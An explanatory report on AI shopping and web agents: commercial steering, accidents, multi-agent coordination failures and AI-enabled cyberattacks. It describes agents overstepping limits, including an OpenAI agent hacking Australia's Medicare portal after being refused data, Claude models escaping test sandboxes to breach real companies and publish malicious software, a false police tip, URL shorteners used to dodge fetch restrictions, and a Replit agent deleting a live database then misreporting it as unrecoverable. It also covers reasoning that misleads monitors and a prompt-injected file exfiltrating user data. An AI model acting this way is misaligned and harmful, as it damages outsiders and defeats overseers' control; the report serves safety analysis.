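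Operators could also sell influence over the agent's recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books were ordinarily placed in search results. The researchers also offered people a dollar in place of their book, and found no significant evidence that those persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less. Persuasion may therefore have changed which publisher made the sale without leaving readers clearly worse off.

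Steering can be harder to spot than a sponsored recommendation. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead the shopper to a worse one through the choice of alternative it displays alongside. This distortion disappears if the agent makes the purchase itself, but the overall effect on shoppers depends on how the market adjusts.

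Online shops would keep some power even over independent agents, because the agents that Allouah and colleagues tested strongly favoured products with the shop's "overall pick" label. A shop that earns less from advertising could start charging for endorsements, perhaps indirectly. Allouah and colleagues also found that a model update could drastically change products' market shares, so a small seller could suddenly lose much of its income when an AI company releases a new version.

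### Data that would settle the net effect

For some time, ordinary sales records will contain too few agent orders to show how agents affect shoppers. If agents place one order in 6,150, a shop with 100,000 orders a month receives about 16 from agents. Researchers would have to recruit several thousand shoppers and give a randomly chosen half of them an agent. They would then compare what each group paid, including delivery and fees, along with the time they spent and the number of purchases they returned.

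Such a trial would show whether an agent helps its user, but not whether it changes prices for everyone else. To measure the effect on prices, operators could introduce a shopping feature in some product categories or regions before others, choosing the order at random. Shops would need to share their prices, profit margins and any commission they paid, and say whether software set their prices.

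If prices and margins both fell where agents were common, agents would be increasing competition. If margins fell but prices didn't, and commissions rose, the agents' operators would be keeping most of the savings. Higher prices would be harder to interpret, because shoppers might be paying more for products that suited them better. Researchers could check this by tracking the prices of identical products. If those prices also rose, mainly in markets where a few sellers used pricing software, tacit collusion would be a likely explanation.

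## How agents cause harm by accident

An agent that buys the wrong headphones mostly costs its own user money. But in 2026, AI companies disclosed accidents that affected outsiders, including an Australian government agency, the Philadelphia police and several companies. The direct damage seems to have been small. Most of the known cases happened in AI companies' own tests, so they are better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often ordinary users' agents do.

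### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and testing. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

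The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, doesn't appear to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team went back through billions of training and test runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

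OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had responded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the agent activity also involved websites and systems linked to the health institute, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal safeguards to an Australian parliamentary committee, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

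### Security tests that reached real companies

AI companies often test a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional story and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target computer. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models left such an exercise and broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. TechSpot attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

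| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public library for Python code. It then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed the software to enter a security company's database | Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it |
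| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | It concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. Two of the three companies hadn't noticed the intrusion, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August, and among them was the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic notified everyone affected and paused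 outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, but has since resumed the tests with more controls.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. A Meta model got into another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The problem is therefore not limited to one developer's training methods.

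In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, but it no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

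### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, making up an example task for each one and carrying it out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time. CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

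Two days later, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four types of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using URL shorteners, which replace a web address with a short link to it, to get around limits in Claude's page-fetching tool

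Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. They may be more relevant to ordinary users, though, because those users often ask agents to fill in forms and fetch data but rarely ask them to hack computers.

Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outsiders from the company's experiments, but if a model has never worked on live websites before its release, it will make its first mistakes there while working for customers. A staged release, starting on copies of websites, would reduce this problem.

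### Causes and safeguards

**Persistence past a restriction.** The Medicare agent had a harmless task, but when one site refused it data, it broke into another. Claude Mythos 5 was similarly persistent. It needed an email address to publish its software on PyPI, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

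The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An operator can limit an agent's working time and failed attempts, and make it report back when it reaches either limit. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, though low ones would also interrupt legitimate long tasks. A tool that blocks forbidden pages should also check where each link leads, because a short link can hide a forbidden address.

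**Discounted evidence.** In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. The company changed its view after further study. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

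Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when they received the same outputs without the preceding work. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but in the middle of the task it tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

These results suggest that a second model could act as a safeguard by judging whether a system is real from the system's output alone, without reading the agent's reasoning, which can mislead a monitor. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its commercial coding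 product would have stopped two of the first three incidents.

Training also helps. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower. But even a much lower rate would be too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

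**Misconfigured access.** Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. Before each run, the test software could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. Anthropic has added a classifier to detect unexpected internet access during a run. When the classifier detects it, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, according to eSecurity Planet.

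**Credentials can be broader than the task requires.** Mythos 5 got into the security company's database with credentials from a machine that had installed its software. Narrower credentials on that machine might have prevented this last step. An operator can similarly protect its own agent's credentials. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, originally ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that could reach only the folder the user had selected. The credentials were kept outside the virtual machine.

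Narrow credentials wouldn't have stopped the Medicare agent, which broke in without any. Restricting the agent to approved sites would have stopped it, but this protection can fail too. InfoQ describes how a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list.

Some of the harm an agent causes can't be reversed. A company with backups can restore records that an agent deletes, but a detective can't recover the time spent on a false lead. An agent should therefore pause before it sends anything important. In one of the October cases, Claude submitted forms to a government website without stopping first, so the software around the model may have to enforce the pause. Browsers usually submit forms with a type of request called POST, and the software could hold each POST request until the user approves it. However,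 many sites also use POST for searches, so users would have to approve some harmless requests.

The same failures can occur in office work. Suppose a company asks an agent to close software accounts that its staff no longer use.

| Cause | What might go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The supplier offers cancellation only to premium customers, so the agent buys a $12,000 upgrade | A spending limit of $0 |
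| Discounted evidence | The agent treats a live customer database as a test copy because its name contains "test" | A second check that sees only the database's contents |
| Misconfigured access | A trial run of the agent is still connected to the real accounts | An automatic connection check before the run |
| Broad credentials | The agent can also close accounts that are in use | A token that works only for the listed accounts |
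| Irreversible action | The agent closes an account that holds the only copy of a contract | An employee's approval, and 30 days to restore the account |

Limits like these cap the damage even when the model behaves badly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this capping the "blast radius" and treats it as a condition for releasing capable agents. The right limits depend on the task. A $0 spending limit suits this task but would stop a shopping agent from buying anything.

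### The missing accident rate

These cases don't show how often agents cause accidents, because the same few incidents can look common or extremely rare depending on which runs they are compared with.

| Serious cases | Runs or records searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 runs of the UK institute's test, with internet access deliberately on | 1 in 5 |
| 6 | 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search | 1 in 23,500 |
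| 7 | 9.2 million records that Anthropic's wider search flagged for signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 | All 481 million records in that wider search | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rows count the same seven runs, which include the six in the row above them. The wider search covered many records unconnected to the internet and many tasks unrelated to hacking, so its rate doesn't indicate what happens when an agent spends a day on live websites. The UK institute's rate doesn't reflect ordinary use either, because it comes from a hacking test with the safeguards off.

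The published cases may also be a small part of all such accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cases by searching old records, and some victims hadn't noticed the harm. An agent that someone runs at home may leave no records for a company to search. Developers also judge the severity of their own accidents, and Anthropic's first account of the July incidents was too favourable to its models. The company has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate the incidents.

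There is much less evidence from ordinary commercial use. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in such use, because customers' agents aren't normally told to attack anything and their safeguards are on. That is plausible for break-ins as serious as these. But the Medicare agent hacked a website while doing an everyday research task. It is unclear whether the safeguards in OpenAI's public models would have stopped it.

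The best-known accident from commercial use happened earlier, in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him the data couldn't be recovered, but he was able to restore it. In response, Replit separated customers' test databases from their live ones. One widely reported case isn't enough to estimate how often such accidents happen.

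Anthropic's monitoring of its Claude Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's published rates. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need 50 of them for a single task, so a rate per completion can make a problem look much rarer than it is for users. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were spread evenly, about one task in 200 would include one. The real figure could be far lower, and many such attempts may harm nobody.

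To produce a useful accident rate, operators would need to publish how many tasks their agents complete and how many accidents they find, and estimate how many they miss. Suppose an operator's agents complete 50 million tasks in a month, and its monitors find 40 in which an agent harmed an outsider. The operator then mixes 1,000 staged accidents into its records, and the monitors catch 800. If they also catch 80% of real accidents, there were about 50 in total, or one per million tasks. An outside auditor should design the staged accidents, because an operator could make them too easy to spot.

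The operator should also separate tasks by what the agent could do. If 49 million of those tasks only involved reading pages and all 50 accidents happened in the other million, the accident rate for tasks that change something was one in 20,000. A customer deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs that figure, not the average. Reports should include how severe each accident was and how long the operator took to find it and tell the people affected. Operators could publish these totals without revealing what any customer asked for.

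Australia may make it mandatory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Its review of the Medicare breach recommends that the government consider this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Such reports would help to count accidents, but calculating an accident rate would still require the number of tasks agents perform.

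## What can go wrong when many agents act at once

A spending limit or a narrow credential caps the harm one agent can do. But it may not help when thousands of agents each stay within their limits and the damage comes from how they affect one another. Researchers disagree about whether good rules for each agent are enough, or whether the system as a whole also needs rules.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) think that if every agent answers to a human owner, and most owners are reasonable, that could be enough for the agents as a group to serve people's interests without rules imposed from above. But in *Governance by Design* (2026), Ruan argues that agents on the open internet also need shared institutions, including ways to enforce rules and settle disputes.

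*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that interactions between agents can go wrong. In conflict, agents that each serve their own user faithfully clash because their users want different things. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, like the pricing software that kept prices high in simulations.

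Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures: agents that know different things, networks that spread errors, competition that rewards bad behaviour, unstable feedback, promises that nobody can rely on, abilities or goals that a group has but its individual members don't, and new opportunities for attackers.

### Feedback, shared errors and congestion

Feedback occurs when agents' reactions change the conditions that other agents react to. Suppose a booking site can answer 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 900. Whenever a request fails, the agent that sent it retries twice in the next minute. If a brief burst of traffic makes 50 requests fail, the site receives 1,000 in the next minute and answers them all. But if the burst makes 200 fail, the site receives 1,300 in the next minute and 300 of them fail. Failures then rise to 500 and 900 in the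 following two minutes, even though the burst is over. Retrying twice is harmless when only one agent does it, but here the combined retries keep the site overloaded. A rule that agents must wait longer before retrying after each failure could prevent the collapse if most of them followed it.

Errors are more dangerous when many agents share a model. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each have a 1% chance of placing a wrong order at a shop on a given day. If they make mistakes independently, the shop gets about ten wrong orders a day and can plan for them. If they all run on one model, they might all misread a new page layout on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten a day, but the shop gets all 1,000 wrong orders on the same day. Testing a single agent would give the same 1% error rate in both cases.

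Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how agents with a shared model behave as a group. In each of 60 rounds, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads. The travel time on a road was:

minutes = 20 + 80 × (share of drivers on that road)

If 50 agents split evenly between two roads, every trip takes 60 minutes. When the researchers told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. They then added a warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch. Almost all the agents avoided the recommended road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

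A better agent would have switched, but if all the agents had improved in the same way, they would have switched together. When the agents received no report and knew only their own past trips, nearly all of them did change roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. If each agent had flipped a coin to choose its road, trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes. A rule for each agent can therefore solve a group problem, but whoever designs it has to consider the whole group.

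The result depends partly on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku and Gemini agents avoid the recommended road more often, but they didn't settle on one road. Groups of people stayed close to an even split. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people took the road the agents avoided.

Agents cause congestion when they compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 people want a table at a full restaurant, and their agents each check for a cancellation once a minute. Each person has a 1% chance of getting the next free table. An agent that checked every second would raise its user's chance to about 38%, so the other agents have a reason to do the same. Once they all do, everyone's chance is 1% again, and the restaurant's site receives 360,000 requests an hour instead of 6,000. A waiting list would remove the reason to keep checking,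 but only the restaurant can provide one.

Agents can also crowd one resource while another sits idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents a choice of two servers, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. The agents had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also knew that such a recovery would last, all nine chose the larger server in each of 24 trials, so the group finished six jobs instead of the possible eight.

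The researchers also gave agents numbers without saying what the numbers were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose agents each had a different number spread their requests better and finished more jobs than groups whose agents all had the same number.

### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

The best-studied precedent involves trading programs much simpler than AI agents. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page collects their reports. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account at length. Much of that account concerns the E-mini, a contract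 whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | Prices fell rapidly while the program sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
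| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price |

The selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders' activity raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, its target would rise from 900 to 2,700. Volume actually rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling ahead of slower traders.

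A minimum price in that one program might have prevented the crash, but nobody knew beforehand which program would need one. The exchange could pause trading without knowing the cause. The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The timing suggests the pause helped, though one crash can't show what would have happened without it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, with an orderly procedure for restarting trading.

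No single body can pause the web the way an exchange can pause trading. A site can stop serving agents, an operator can stop its own, and a large CDN can block agents across many sites, but other agents would keep running. Even in 2010, pausing trading in the E-mini didn't prevent the extreme trades in individual shares. Investigators did have records of which account made each E-mini trade, but there is no shared log of agents' visits to websites.

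The comparison also exaggerates the danger, because every E-mini trade can move the same price, while two agents booking hotels in different cities barely affect each other. A closer parallel would be agents that all depend on one ticket seller, payment service or AI provider. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses in safety-critical systems, and perhaps stagger model updates so that agents don't all change at once.

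### Teams that do worse than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team. The agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 test cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the trade-off chosen by a single agent with the one chosen by a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

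With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, so it missed about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or tests on a different task.

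Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Each coder worked on its own part, and teams less often tested the complete system or fixed the harm they found. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in this task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Group chats didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were looking for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety document and give one coder the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the system. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. The study tested only Claude models, in teams run by one operator who could assign these roles.

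On the open web, agents mostly work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows three of the paper's four settings, with Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other.

| What the users shared | What the researchers scored | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Team with a strong remedy |
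|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

The computing budget problem was solved by adding an agent that led the others and put the most valuable jobs first. The software queue problem was solved by telling every agent the order of priority and dropping the last change. In the clinic, it was enough to give clearer instructions, such as an instruction not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit.

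Larger teams did worse with the shared budget, partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group's total score can hide losses to individual users.

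In the remaining setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a special request. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it before ordering. Adding rules to the agents' instructions helped teams of Claude agents somewhat. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering software so that an agent couldn't check out with unread messages. With that change, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without it.

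Good instructions for each agent were therefore enough in the clinic, while the group order benefited from a rule in the shared software. Such instructions and rules are easier to introduce where someone runs the platform. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that strangers' agents on the web may have no leader and no common instructions.

### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

In 2026 researchers could also watch a large open population of agents. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January. Its agents typically used OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run themselves. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion, invented a secret language and written manifestos against humanity.

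People were behind much of this. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got around the site's agent checks to run spam campaigns. Security researchers cited in Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw also let people post as any agent. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all comments in Li's main sample, nearly all of them on one day.

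Li used the timing of posts to separate agents' behaviour from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or longer, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of its posting intervals by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to score, Li treats the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous account.

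Posting times are an imperfect test of whether a person is directing an agent, because an agent can post irregularly on its own. Li mainly checks the test against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours, and Li reasons that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice. But Li also reports a high share of regular accounts over the first few days, which he attributes to their not needing to be reconnected. These explanations can't both be right, so the percentages are rough. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but didn't verify that the accounts it studied were non-human.

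Agents on Moltbook rarely responded to one another for long. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. Ruan cites a study in which about 12% of 770,000 registered agents were active and attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7% of the time. Feedback requires agents to respond to one another, so Moltbook provides little evidence about what would happen if agents depended on each other for prices, bookings or payments.

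### Early signs of a wider failure

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced an internet-wide failure to interactions between AI agents. Paliskara and colleagues name two serious incidents involving groups of agents: the break-in at Hugging Face and the hijacking of a public wiki. Both involved OpenAI's agents and particular targets, and neither spread across the web among agents run by different people. The lack of a wider failure is only mildly reassuring, since agents are still rare and many sites can't recognise them.

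An early sign would be different users' agents making the same choices at the same time more often than people do. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop each day, and each has a 10% chance of buying a certain kettle. If they choose independently, they should buy between about 80 and 120 kettles on most days. If their purchases swing between 20 and 400 while other customers' purchases stay steady, the agents are probably reacting to the same thing. A swing just after a model update would suggest that many of them use the same model.

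Other signs would point to the other mechanisms. If agents' requests keep rising after a site has fixed a fault, their retries may be overloading the site and causing more retries. If one supplier turns agents away while an equally good one has spare capacity, the agents are probably crowding onto the first. One shop could easily mistake a popular product or a sale for a problem with agents, but a CDN or payment company could check whether the same pattern appeared at hundreds of shops in the same hour.

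## How agents are misused for attacks and fraud

Some people direct their own agents to break into networks, defraud people or flood a public body with submissions. Others hijack someone else's agent, usually by planting text where the agent will read it. A rule that holds users responsible for what their agents do might deter the first group, but it could also make the victims of hijacking liable for harm that someone else caused.

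### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns agentic offensive frameworks, programs originally built to test an organisation's defences. An attacker sets a goal, and the software pursues it against many targets at once, using the same loop that lets an agent book a hotel.

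The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that such campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. People still direct the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI didn't name any victims or announce any arrests, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but it doesn't say how many or separate failed attempts from break-ins.

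The security company CrowdStrike found that a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. That success rate is below 5%, but an attacker who can try hundreds of organisations at once doesn't need a high one. Microsoft described another group whose agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, that group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

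The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a regulator. From April to June, companies reported fewer than 200 cases of unauthorised access a month. They reported 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October.

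Agents may not have caused all of this rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com's staff, says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. It also says that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so a single break-in may produce dozens of reports. But the true total is probably higher, because the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

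### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) likewise concludes that attackers use the same techniques on the same vulnerabilities, but faster and against more organisations.

Lower costs can do a lot of harm even if the methods are old. For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth trying if:

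chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose an attack by skilled people costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The target has to be worth more than $200,000 for the attack to be profitable on average. If an agent succeeds equally often for $200 per attempt, the target only has to be worth more than $4,000, so many small businesses become worth attacking.

Agents also search more thoroughly than people. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that an attacker's agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But this activity is noisy, so it is easy to detect, at least until someone builds stealthier tools. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

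### The test of a hardened network

The most capable models can do more than these attacks required. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate way in. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no login details for it. They received a goal and no human help.

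| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Progress has been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

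Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect what the public versions will do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. One standard protection was off, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a human expert working with the model, or a larger budget, might have improved the results.

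AISI saw the models do original research and build their own tools, whereas the NCSC saw attackers exploit old weaknesses. Both findings can be true, because attackers have little need for original research while old weaknesses still work. The NCSC attributes the low cost of current attacks largely to free frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what attackers could do with a leading model and no safeguards than of what they do now.

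Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports an outside test on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

### Fraud, fake accounts and mass submissions

There is less public evidence on fraud than on break-ins, and it is older. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested automated phishing in a 2024 study with 101 participants. An AI tool researched each person online and wrote them a personal email, and 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails got 12% to click. The groups were small and the study measured clicks rather than thefts, but it suggests that fraudsters can now send everyone the kind of message they once saved for valuable targets.

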